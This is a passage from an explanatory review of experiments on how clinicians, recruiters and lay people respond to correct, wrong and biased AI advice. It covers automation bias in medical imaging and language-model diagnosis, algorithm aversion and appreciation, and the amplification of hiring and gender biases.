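Experience made little difference to radiologists' accuracy when the AI's suggestion was correct. More experienced radiologists did much better when it was wrong, but even the most experienced misjudged more than half of those mammograms.

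These figures probably overstate the harm. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the experiment didn't measure how well the radiologists would have done alone, and they would surely have misjudged some images anyway. The fall from 82.3% to 45.5% therefore includes the loss of a correct suggestion as well as the effect of a wrong one. The researchers also chose the run of correct suggestions at the start and the 30% error rate that followed, and a radiologist using a real system would meet a different pattern of errors.

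In a smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers searched 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in weakened blood vessels), once with AI and once without. In some scans, the AI marked an aneurysm where there was none. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans as unremarkable without the AI, but only 23% with it. The share fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced readers. But each group contributed only 30 readings under each condition, too few to conclude that long experience keeps readers from being misled.

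Wrong advice can cause missed diagnoses as well as false alarms. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites earlier research on cancer-detection software in which incorrect prompts led readers to miss cancers they had correctly identified without help.

Jabbour and colleagues ran a much larger experiment on clinicians who were not imaging specialists. They surveyed hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states between April 2022 and January 2023, according to The Hospitalist. Each participant read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The 457 participants were right about 73% of the time without AI, one of the researchers explains in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could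 be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

Predictions from a standard AI model raised diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 points, MDedge reported. Predictions from a systematically biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, to about 62%, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023). At those rates, biased advice on one patient cancels the benefit of standard advice on about four. Explaining the model's reasoning made little difference to the harm, since biased predictions with explanations still lowered accuracy by about nine points, according to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*.

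Some of this harm may occur whether the wrong advice comes from a machine or a person. In an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* summarises the experiment as showing that wrong advice significantly reduced accuracy whatever its label. Dratsch and Jabbour did not compare AI advice with human advice, so their participants may have been responding as they would to any bad second opinion.

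Specialists can also rely little on a machine's advice. Küper and colleagues found in 2025 that 223 dermatologists relied more on correct AI advice than on wrong advice, but not heavily on either. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* contrasts them with the participants in a 2026 pilot study, most of them nurses, who accepted half of the wrong recommendations. These participants reported less trust in the wrong recommendations than in the correct ones. They evidently sensed a problem but often accepted the advice anyway, perhaps because it was plausible or hard to check.

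### Wrong advice from language models

The radiologists saw only a category, but a language model can present a wrong diagnosis in confident prose. The review *Augmentation or erosion* suggests that such fluency plausibly strengthens automation bias, but it found no study that tested this directly. Recent experiments do show how professionals respond when a language model is wrong.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial conducted in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 physicians in the trial had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside ordinary medical resources. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in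 three of the six recommendations.

Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those given recommendations with planted errors scored 73.3%. The difference was 14 points after statistical adjustment. The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the other group. About 70% of participants consulted the model, though they didn't have to, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

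The 14-point average includes three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the gap on the three flawed cases was about 28 points. The trial shows that 20 hours of training did not make physicians immune to errors in the advice. As with the mammograms, however, the comparison is with correct advice. No group worked without ChatGPT, so we don't know whether the physicians would have done better without a partly unreliable adviser.

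*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* was a 2026 randomised simulation in which a voice-based assistant built on a language model suggested diagnoses while doctors questioned simulated patients. When the assistant was wrong, doctors who saw its suggestion made the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 cases (57%). Doctors who didn't see the suggestion made that diagnosis in 19 of 47 cases (40%). Most of the apparent over-reliance would therefore have occurred without any advice. The difference of about 16 points was not statistically significant, so it could be due to chance.

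The results were similar outside medicine. In *AI Knows Best*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 members of the public to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. GPT-4 supplied a verdict that was wrong in 4 of every 20 tasks. When it was wrong, the tutors gave the same wrong answer 66% of the time, compared with 52% when they saw no verdict. The public did so 76% of the time, compared with 54%. Seeing the wrong verdict raised the error rate by about 14 percentage points for tutors and 22 for the public.

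Better judgement from training probably doesn't explain why the tutors resisted wrong advice more. Without AI, they were right in 70% of tasks and the lay participants in 71%. The tutors seem to have been less willing to take advice in general, since they also overrode GPT-4 more often when it was right.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) traced individual decisions before and after advice. The researchers asked 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries to answer 16 questions each. After recording an answer, the physician saw one from CORA and could then change their own. CORA, a system that used the language model Llama-4 Scout, searched guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cited its sources. All the physicians worked both without and with advice, so this was not a randomised trial.

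The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of 736 decisions, 110 changed from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong. Where only the physician had been right, the physician switched to the wrong answer in 17 of 48 cases (35%). The other six changes from right to wrong happened although CORA was right. Where only CORA had been right, the physician switched to the right answer in 110 of 171 cases (64%). The physicians could therefore tell good advice from bad to some extent, unlike the imaginary person with 100 tissue samples, who switched 60% of the time whether the advice was right or wrong.

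Chanda and colleagues argue that this pattern is not automation bias, which they take to mean adopting nearly all advice, right or wrong. That standard is stricter than the usual definition, under which a physician who abandons a right answer in a third of such cases may well be biased towards the machine, though less so than one who does it every time.

Before making a final decision, each physician had to judge whether the sources CORA cited supported its answer. When CORA was wrong, physicians gave up a right answer in 2 of the 25 cases where they found no support for CORA's answer, and in 15 of the 23 where they thought at least one source supported it. Skitka had hoped that people would make fewer errors if they took in more information before deciding. These physicians did consult the sources, but in those 15 cases they concluded that the sources supported a wrong answer. However, the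 researchers didn't assign the citations' apparent support at random, and a physician who is already inclined to accept an answer may read its sources more generously.

### When wrong advice meets an ordinary error

People misjudge probabilities even when no machine advises them. They often ignore how common something is, an error called base-rate neglect. Suppose that 1% of women who have a screening mammogram have breast cancer, and that the test detects 80% of cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer and 8 of them test positive. But 99 of the 990 healthy women also test positive, so only 8 of the 107 women with a positive result, about 7%, have cancer. Many people, including doctors, put the figure near 80% because they overlook how few of the women screened have cancer.

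Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, tested how a machine's errors combine with this one by asking 46 lay people in Britain to diagnose 120 fictitious patients each. Participants used a list of symptoms to choose between a common cold, influenza and the tropical disease dengue. They had read that colds are extremely common and that dengue is very rare in Europe. They chose once alone and again after seeing an AI model's advice. For 60 patients, the advice came from a model trained on equal numbers of cases of all three diseases. For the other 60, it came from a model trained on cases that were about 90% dengue. The researchers selected patients so that each model was right exactly half the time.

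Advice from the balanced model reduced the odds of choosing dengue over a cold by 21%, while advice from the skewed model raised them by 58%. The skewed model's error also began to affect participants' own first judgements, and they chose dengue more often before seeing the advice as the trials went on.

In individual cases, however, participants resisted the skewed model more. When only the participant was right, they switched to the model's wrong answer about 25% of the time if it was skewed and 42% if it was balanced. When only the model was right, they accepted its advice 12% of the time if it was skewed and 55% if it was balanced. They had apparently noticed that something was wrong with the skewed model. A researcher who counted only switches to wrong answers would have judged the skewed model safer, even though its users were learning to see dengue in ordinary symptoms.

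The evidence for base-rate neglect is mixed. Before receiving any advice, participants chose dengue less often than a cold, although they treated influenza and colds as about equally likely. The patients also came from a data set in which all three diseases were equally common, so dengue was a more plausible diagnosis in the experiment than it would be in Britain. Outside an experiment, few people would keep using a medical tool that was wrong half the time.

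### Pairs against the better of the two

Despite these errors, a person with an AI adviser may still decide better than the person would alone, though doing better than the AI alone is harder. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to use either GPT-4 plus their usual resources or the usual resources alone. The physicians had an hour to work through up to six cases. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, which was not a statistically significant difference. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

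Several of the other experiments allow the same comparison.

| Experiment | People alone | People with the machine | Machine alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka, simulated flights | 84% | 89% | 88% |
| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis | 74% | 76% | about 90% |
| Chen and colleagues, tutors | 70% | 70–73% | 80% |
| Chen and colleagues, lay people | 71% | 74–77% | 80% |
| Chanda and colleagues, dermatology | 71% | 83% | 88% |

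The ranges for the tutors and lay people cover different ways of displaying GPT-4's verdict. The 88% for dermatology is calculated from individual decisions, with CORA's answer right in 644 of 736. People did better with the machine than without it in every row, though sometimes only slightly. They did as well as the machine itself only in the simulated flights.

*AI Consilium* (2026) lists two later randomised trials with similar outcomes. In the 2025 trial, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks than those without it, but they took longer and did not clearly beat GPT-4 alone. In 2026, Everett and colleagues found that doctors diagnosed better with AI, whether it gave the first or second opinion, but they did not clearly beat the AI alone either.

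A 2024 meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many experiments) by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The 2026 meta-analyses of language models in medicine that *AI Consilium* cites use an easier standard, whether clinicians do better with a model than without one. On average they do, but the benefit varies widely and may be inflated because journals prefer positive results.

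A pair does worse than its machine when the person loses more by not following good advice than they gain by rejecting bad advice. In the dermatology experiment, physicians kept a right answer despite wrong advice from CORA 31 times, but ended up with a wrong answer 67 times when CORA had given them the right one.

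## When do people reject good advice because a machine gave it?

The dermatology physicians who ended up with a wrong answer when CORA was right were not necessarily prejudiced against computers. Some people distrust machines before seeing one at work, others trust a machine until it makes a mistake, and others think so highly of their own judgement that they would ignore anyone's advice.

Strictly speaking, people are prejudiced against a machine only if they distrust it before seeing how it performs. Losing trust after it makes a mistake is a response to evidence, even if an excessive one, and an overconfident person would ignore a human colleague's advice too. Prior distrust, lost trust and overconfidence can all lead to the same final decision, so researchers need different comparisons to tell them apart.

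| Reason for ignoring good advice | Comparison that isolates it |
|---|---|
| Distrust in advance | Identical advice with a machine's label or a person's, before anyone sees results |
| Lost trust after a mistake | People who have watched the machine perform and people who haven't |
| Overconfidence | Choosing between the machine and oneself, and choosing between the machine and another person |

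### Before anyone has seen the machine's results

In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) asked 202 people to estimate a man's weight from a photograph. Everyone then saw the same advice, 163 pounds, one pound below his true weight. Some participants read that an algorithm had calculated it, and others that it was the average guess of earlier participants. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm averaged those guesses. The researchers repeated the comparison with forecasts of songs' chart positions and predictions of how attractive one stranger would find another.

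| Task | Participants | Weight of advice, machine label | Weight of advice, human label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body weight | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Chart positions | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Romantic attraction | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

People gave the advice more weight when they thought it came from a machine, a preference that Logg and colleagues call algorithm appreciation. The team showed the materials from the attraction experiment to 119 researchers in their own field, who on average predicted the opposite result.

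People can prefer a machine's advice and still give it far too little weight. In a further experiment with 671 people, Logg and colleagues described the human advice as one person's guess and the machine's advice as based on the guesses of 314 people. To be as accurate as possible, participants should have moved their estimates about halfway towards the person's guess and all the way towards the machine's. They moved 24% of the way towards the person's guess and 34% towards the machine's, so they gave the machine's advice more weight but also underweighted it by more.

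Unlike Logg's participants, the clinicians in the 2021 ECG experiment leaned towards the human adviser, but that adviser was a senior cardiologist, while Logg's human advisers were anonymous members of the public. Whether people prefer advice labelled as human or machine depends partly on who the human is.

Whether people reject a machine's advice may also depend on the task. *We and It* (Chugunova and Sele, 2020) reviews 118 experiments and concludes that people accept machines more readily for analytical work than for social or moral matters, though romantic attraction is an exception. One field experiment in the review looks like prejudice against the machine. Chatbots that made sales calls for financial services sold about as much as experienced salespeople when customers didn't know they were talking to a machine. When customers were told at the start, purchases fell by almost 80%. These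 customers described the chatbots as less knowledgeable, although the recorded calls showed no difference in performance. But some of them may have objected to a machine selling to them rather than doubted its advice.

### After the machine makes a mistake

The best-known evidence that people reject advice from machines comes from five experiments in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In the first, 361 people played admissions officers at a business school. They read applications from real former students and predicted how each had ranked among their classmates. A statistical model also predicted the rankings, using the same information.

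The researchers randomly divided participants into four groups. Over 15 practice rounds, one group saw the model's forecasts and the results, another made their own forecasts and saw the results, and a third made their own forecasts and saw both the model's and the results. The fourth skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for the next 10 students, at $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the actual result.

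The model was more accurate than people were. Its predictions were off by an average of 23 percentiles, compared with 27 for the people who saw both its predictions and their own. Yet people who had seen how the model performed were less likely to choose it than people who hadn't. Two experiments, with 410 and 1,036 people, found the same effect when the task was to rank American states by their number of airline passengers, even though people's average error was nearly twice the model's. Seeing a human make mistakes did not significantly reduce people's willingness to choose the human.

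Overconfidence cannot explain all of this. In another experiment, 354 people chose between the model and a stranger from the first experiment. Those who had seen the model's forecasts were again less likely to choose it, even though they were not judging their own ability.

Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in a machine more quickly than in a human who makes the same mistake. In their data, people also seem to start with expectations of both that are far too high. In the largest experiment, people without any practice expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right and expected to get 17 right themselves. The model actually got 6 right, and people got 2. People who had watched the model expected about 15 from it, and people who had made their own forecasts expected about 8 from themselves. By this measure, experience roughly halved both estimates,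 and much of the lost trust was a justified correction.

The choices of people who had seen both themselves and the model perform are harder to justify. They still expected the model to get more states exactly right than they would, yet many bet on themselves. Even among participants who thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect prediction, 63% of those who hadn't seen it perform chose it, compared with 55% of those who had. Participants also thought that people were better than the model at learning from mistakes. Someone who believes this may expect a machine to repeat an error that a person would correct.

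People don't always lose trust in a machine that makes early mistakes. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves. The first three were all correct for half the participants and all wrong for the other half, but this made no significant difference to how people treated the next seven. Dietvorst's participants saw the true result after every forecast, while Beck's had to spot the errors themselves, and any errors they missed couldn't reduce their trust.

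### Taking advice and giving up the decision

Logg's and Dietvorst's results conflict less than the terms "appreciation" and "aversion" suggest. Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm make a mistake. Logg and colleagues point out that people in Dietvorst's experiments who had seen no results either preferred the model or were indifferent. So neither set of experiments shows a general prejudice against machines when people first encounter them. But people who use a diagnostic program every day will eventually see it fail, so the appreciation Logg measured may not last.

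The two teams also gave people different amounts of control. Logg's participants received advice, could move part of the way towards it, and made the final decision. Dietvorst's participants had to let the model make all their paid forecasts or make them all themselves. Chugunova and Sele find the same division across the wider literature, where people are willing to rely on a machine's support, sometimes too heavily, but dislike giving up the decision entirely.

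Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) later found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. A person deciding with an AI adviser can always do that, so the 2015 experiments are better evidence about replacing people with machines than about pairing people with machines.

### Confidence in one's own judgement

Logg and colleagues used Dietvorst's airline task to test whether people rely on a model less when the alternative is their own estimate. They gave 403 people no information about past performance. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% staked their bonus on the model, compared with 66% when it was their own. Both groups had almost the same confidence in the model, so the 22-point gap reflects how people viewed their own estimates.

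One of Dietvorst's experiments also supports this. All 206 participants saw both the model's forecasts and their own, but some could earn the bonus by coming within 20 percentiles of the truth instead of five. The easier target made those participants more confident in themselves and no less confident in the model, and fewer of them chose the model.

Professionals may have even more faith in their own judgement. Logg and colleagues asked 70 American national security professionals and 301 members of the public to do the weight-guessing task and make three forecasts, including whether Britain would formally start leaving the European Union before July 2017. The public relied more on advice when it was labelled as an algorithm's. The professionals relied little on advice under either label, and their forecasts were less accurate than the public's when the advice was labelled as an algorithm's.

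The loss of accuracy is less certain than the reluctance to take advice, because the evidence for it comes from only three forecasts. In one of them, the advice gave a 12% chance of sanctions over a cyber attack, and the sanctions were imposed two days before the deadline.

A fact-checking experiment separates distrust of the machine from overconfidence more precisely. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) asked people online to judge whether statements were true and showed them an AI's estimate of the probability that each one was. The estimates were calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the statements the AI rated 90% likely to be true were true. When the AI was confident, people would have been right more often if they had followed it.

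The researchers then estimated how much weight participants gave to the AI's estimates and to their own impressions. Participants gave the AI about the right weight but gave their own impressions far too much, which almost entirely explains why their answers ended up too far from the AI's. Telling such people that the AI is reliable wouldn't address the problem, because they don't doubt that it is.

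### Do attitudes to AI predict both errors?

A group's average results can show both under-reliance (rejecting correct advice) and over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) even if no individual makes both errors. Beck and colleagues surveyed attitudes to AI a week before the greenhouse gas task, which 1,230 of the respondents completed. Sceptics rejected correct suggestions more often, and enthusiasts accepted wrong ones more often.

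Sceptics were also more accurate overall, but the experiment favoured them because four of the seven suggestions that counted towards the results were wrong. Someone who rejected every suggestion would have scored 57%, and someone who accepted every suggestion would have scored 43%. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, the same suspicion could easily make a person less accurate.

People can also reject a correct suggestion for reasons other than distrust. One of Beck's correct suggestions concerned BlackBerry's emissions, and only 21% of participants judged it correctly. They needed to understand two ways of accounting for emissions from purchased electricity to recognise that it was right, and many probably rejected it because they didn't know those accounting rules.

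Beck attributed every suggestion to an AI, so the sceptics might have been just as suspicious of suggestions from a human. Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, asked 295 people to decide whether each of 80 faces was real or computer-generated. Every face came with a prediction attributed to either a human or an AI, and half the predictions were wrong. On average, people agreed with the prediction for 48.4 faces when it was attributed to an AI and 46.9 when it was attributed to a human, a difference that was not statistically significant.

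The guidance seems to have made people about 10 percentage points more likely to choose its answer, whether it was right or wrong. Participants agreed with 76% of correct predictions and 43% of wrong ones. In an earlier experiment, people classified faces from the same collection correctly about 67% of the time without guidance. Someone that accurate who ignored the predictions would agree with about 67% of the correct ones and 33% of the wrong ones. Pearson and colleagues infer that people used the guidance strategically, relying on it more when it was useful, but people who ignored it would have shown almost the same gap.

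People with less negative views of AI were worse at telling real faces from artificial ones when the guidance was labelled as coming from AI. There was no significant relation under the human label. This fits Beck's finding that enthusiasts miss more of a machine's errors, but the evidence is weaker than Beck's because participants reported their attitudes after the task, which may have influenced those attitudes. Positive views of AI, measured separately, did not predict performance. The relation between negative views and performance may also differ little between the two labels, even though it was significant under only one.

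Experience with AI may matter as well as attitudes. Beck and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Horowitz and Kahn as evidence that knowledge of AI influences whether people rely on it too little or too much. Horowitz and Kahn gave national security scenarios to 9,000 people in nine countries. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it. Those with a little more tended towards automation bias, which levelled off among the most experienced. A little experience may therefore turn aversion into over-reliance, but people had acquired their experience before the experiment, so those with more of it may have differed in other ways too.

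### How one radiologist can rely on AI too much and too little

Individuals can also make both errors. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. For each patient, a radiologist saw the X-ray alone, or with the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. The researchers compared the radiologists' assessments with the average judgement of five experienced chest specialists.

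The AI would assign a higher probability to a patient with a condition than to one without it about 85% of the time, which made it more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Optimally combining its predictions with the radiologists' own assessments would have raised that figure to 88%.

The radiologists did not achieve this gain. With AI, their assessments moved about 18% closer to its predictions, but their average accuracy did not improve. Clinical history, which the AI had not seen, reduced their average error by 4%. AI predictions made uncertain radiologists more accurate and confident ones less accurate, and these effects cancelled out in the average.

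Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, and they treated those predictions as independent of their own reading, although both were based largely on the same X-ray.

Suppose a radiologist thinks a patient is as likely to have a condition as not, so the odds are 1 to 1. The AI has detected something the radiologist missed, and its prediction should multiply the odds by 9, raising the probability to 90%. A radiologist who relies on the AI too little, giving its prediction half its proper weight, multiplies the odds by 3, the square root of 9, and raises the probability to only 75%.

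In another patient, the AI gives the same prediction, but bases it on a faint shadow that the radiologist has already taken into account. The prediction therefore adds little and should multiply the odds by only 1.5, which gives 60%. The radiologist again multiplies by 3 and reaches 75%, which is too high. Multiplying by 3 both times produces opposite errors because the advice contained different amounts of new information.

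If radiologists only underweighted AI predictions, the predictions would still help, but less than they could. The harm comes from radiologists counting the same evidence twice. Getting them to trust the AI more would improve diagnoses where they underweight its predictions, but worsen diagnoses where they double-count evidence.

The experiment doesn't show that radiologists underweighted the predictions because a machine made them. No radiologists were told that the same predictions came from a human, and they might discount a colleague's opinion just as much. In a survey afterwards, only 16% said the AI was inaccurate.

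The results raise doubts about pairing every radiologist with an AI. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most cases should go to either a radiologist alone or the AI alone, unless radiologists can learn to combine the AI's predictions with their own judgment properly. If they could, many more cases should go to a radiologist working with the AI.

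## Does biased advice make people's decisions about others more biased?

An AI's errors in hiring or sentencing may mostly affect one group, whereas a misread X-ray can affect any patient. For example, a program that underrates women's applications can lead an unprejudiced recruiter to make decisions that are biased against women. Selective adherence, in which people apply sound advice unequally, is a separate problem.

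Biased advice can affect a person in three ways. The person may pass on the machine's bias, making decisions that are biased in the same direction as the advice, without any change in their own judgement. The advice may add to a bias the person already has. Or it may create a new bias that remains after the advice stops.

Suppose a recruiter repeatedly chooses between a man and a woman with equal qualifications. These invented figures show how often the recruiter picks the man in each case:

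| Effect of the advice | Alone, before | With neutral advice | With advice favouring men | Alone, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes a bias on | 50% | 50% | 70% | 50% |
| Adds to a bias | 60% | 60% | 75% | 60% or more |
| Creates a bias | 50% | 50% | 70% | 60% |

Comparing biased advice with neutral advice shows whether the bias changed the recruiter's decisions or whether any advice would have. An unaided round before the advice shows whether the recruiter was already biased. Only an unaided round afterwards can show whether the recruiter learned the adviser's bias or merely passed it on. Few experiments include both kinds of advice and both unaided rounds.

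### Equally qualified applicants

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people in the United States to screen applicants for 16 jobs. Half the jobs were well paid, such as nurse practitioner, and half were poorly paid, such as housekeeper. For each job, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Four applicants were qualified, two of them white men and two of them Black, Asian or Hispanic men. The fifth was unqualified, so an attentive participant had to pick two men from one group and one from the other. Names and memberships of student and heritage societies indicated each applicant's race.

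Everyone screened applicants for one job without advice and then for three more with an AI's recommendations, which the researchers had written. The AI recommended one applicant from each group in one scenario and two from the same group in another. The remaining scenario used a moderate bias, which the researchers took from a simulation with three real language models. When those models ranked CVs, white men got about three quarters of the top places, even for the poorly paid jobs. Other participants saw this bias reversed.

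The table shows how often participants chose two white men and one other man, as estimated by the researchers' statistical model.

| AI's recommendations | Well-paid jobs | Poorly paid jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Balanced | 49% | 54% |
| All favour white men | 90% | 85% |
| About three quarters favour white men | 75% | 70% |
| About one quarter favour white men | 25% | 23% |
| All favour the other men | 9% | 14% |

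Participants had no significant racial preference without advice, and balanced advice did not give them one. The gap between 41% and 54% for poorly paid jobs could be due to chance. When the advice was biased, their choices followed it in either direction. The experiment therefore shows people passing on the AI's bias. It can't show whether they learned the bias, because they decided without advice only in the first scenario, before they had seen any.

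Participants also lost nothing by following the AI. The four qualified applicants were about equally good, so a participant could reasonably let the AI break the tie. Each participant saw only one scenario with a moderate bias and one with an extreme bias, which gave them little chance to notice a pattern. The experiment doesn't show that people would reject a clearly better applicant because an AI recommended someone else. But real recruiters often face near ties, and software that always breaks them in favour of the same group would discriminate against many people.

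Wilson and colleagues report that taking an implicit association test before making decisions may help. The test times how quickly people sort words and pictures to measure how closely they associate race with status. When participants compared white applicants with Black or Hispanic ones for well-paid jobs, those who had taken the test first favoured the Black or Hispanic applicants about 13 percentage points more often than those who had not, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. The test's effect varied with the status of the job but not detectably with the advice, so the test may have changed whom participants preferred without making them rely less on the AI.

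Among participants who said the recommendations had not been important to them, extreme advice moved choices by only 4 points on average when it matched the usual stereotype, with white men for well-paid jobs and other men for poorly paid ones, but by 49 points when it contradicted the stereotype. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people recognise a familiar bias more easily. They also cite a 2024 experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, in which people relied less on advice that favoured either German or Turkish applicants once they noticed the bias.

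### Real biographies, with right and wrong answers

*Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring* (Peng, Nushi and colleagues, 2022) used a hiring task with right and wrong answers. Online workers read eight real biographies without names and picked the four that belonged to a given profession. The other four came from a similar profession, so a participant might have to tell surgeons from other physicians. The biographies from each profession were split equally between men and women.

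Some participants worked alone. Others saw recommendations from a neural network, from a simpler model that weighs which words appear in a text, or from a program that picked at random. All three kinds of advice looked the same on screen. The researchers measured bias as the percentage of qualified women whom participants picked minus the percentage of qualified men they picked. The table gives this gap in percentage points, and a positive figure means that participants favoured women.

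| Who made the selection | Paralegals | Surgeons | Teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | +9 | −6 | +10 |
| Word model alone | +23 | −16 | +4 |
| People with the word model | +15 | −16 | +7 |
| Neural network alone | +11 | −7 | +3 |
| People with the neural network | +3 | −3 | +2 |
| People with random advice | +7 | −13 | +3 |

For paralegals, the word model's advice seems to have added to an existing bias. People alone favoured women by 9 points, and people with the word model favoured them by 15. For surgeons, people alone favoured men by 6 points, which was not statistically significant, and people with the word model favoured men by 16. Much of that increase may have had nothing to do with the model's bias, because people with random advice favoured men by 13 points, even though the random picks had no significant gap.

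When people worked with the neural network, they showed no significant gender gap in any of the six professions tested, even in professions where people alone and the network alone each showed one. Peng and colleagues conclude that the network reduced human bias, but they tested whether each gap differed from zero, not whether it was smaller than the gap for people working alone. They also write that the network had no significant bias, although they report significant gaps for it in three of the six professions.

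People followed the word model more than the neural network. When the word model was wrong, people's choices matched its recommendation 70–81% of the time, depending on the profession. When the neural network was wrong, they matched 50–66% of the time, about the same as for random advice. Peng and colleagues suggest that people found the word model's choices easier to understand, but this is a guess, since participants saw no explanations.

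The advice people followed more also made them more accurate. They identified 66–75% of the right candidates with the word model, 61–70% with the neural network and 52–61% alone. But the word model also left the largest gender gaps, so an employer who looked only at accuracy would have chosen the more biased option.

People may cope better with a bias they know about. In *Human Response to an AI-Based Decision Support System* (Solans, Beretta and colleagues, 2022), more than 400 people played a game in which they drilled for oil on a map. Drilling in a forest had an environmental cost. Some players got advice from an AI that ignored this cost, and the researchers told them so. When the cost was low, players scored about 74 points per move with the biased advice and 75 with unbiased advice. When it was high, they scored 71 with the biased advice and 74 with unbiased advice.

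The players evidently corrected for most of the bias, but the game made this easy because they could see the forest on the map and their score after every move. A recruiter, by contrast, rarely finds out how a rejected applicant would have done. The game also involved no social groups, so it shows that people can correct a visible error but doesn't show whether they would recognise prejudice.

### Stereotypes people already hold

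Wilson's participants had no measurable racial preference that the advice could strengthen. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025) used a task in which people do rely on stereotypes, that of judging strangers' characters from photographs. They ran four experiments with 782 people in total.

Participants first looked at men's and women's faces without advice and picked the traits that seemed to fit each person. They then did the same for new faces with an AI's advice. The researchers calculated how stereotyped each participant's choices were before and after the advice, using ratings they already had of how strongly people associate each trait with men or women. In two experiments, the AI only recommended traits. In the other two, the language model GPT-3.5 wrote a description of the person around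 three traits the researchers had selected.

Participants stereotyped more when they received advice that matched gender stereotypes than they had when deciding alone. Advice that contradicted the stereotypes reversed their original bias. When the AI gave no explanation, advice that matched stereotypes had more influence than advice that contradicted them. GPT-3.5's fuller descriptions made the advice that contradicted stereotypes more persuasive.

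This is clearer evidence than the paralegal figures that advice can add to an existing bias, because the researchers recorded each participant's own starting point. It doesn't show how biased GPT-3.5 is, since the researchers chose the traits it wrote about. Participants also had no facts about the strangers that could have contradicted the AI, whereas a recruiter with a CV can check a stereotyped description against it. Their answers also had no consequences for anyone.

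### What remains when the advice stops

An employer can stop the harm from biased software by switching it off if recruiters are only passing on its bias, but not if they have learned it. The best evidence on whether people learn such a bias comes from a task that didn't involve judging people.

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, showed participants images of fictitious tissue samples with dark and light cells. In one version, a sample was positive for an invented disease if most of its cells were dark. An AI labelled 50 of 60 samples correctly but called the other ten positive, even though only 40% of their cells were dark. The mistake was not hard to see, since people without advice misjudged those samples only about 6% of the time.

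In the first experiment, with 169 students, those with the AI misjudged an average of 2.2 of the ten samples, compared with 0.7 for those without it. The other two experiments added a round without advice. Vicente and Matute later repeated the test with 86 medical students in *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning* (2025). Their two co-authors included Cabitza, who had blamed the dyadic design in 2021. The table gives the error rates for samples with 40% dark cells.

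| Experiment | With the AI | Same people afterwards, without it | People who had never had the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second experiment, 199 people | 35% | 18% | 5–6% |
| Third experiment, 197 people | 37% | 33% | 7% |
| Medical students, 86 people | 35% | 26% | 1% |

People who had worked with the AI kept making the same mistake when they later worked without its advice. In the third experiment, the other half of the participants worked alone first and then received the AI's advice. Their error rate rose from 7% to 37%, so practice on their own had not protected them. Noticing the AI's mistakes was not enough either, since 81% of participants in that experiment said they had detected errors in its advice.

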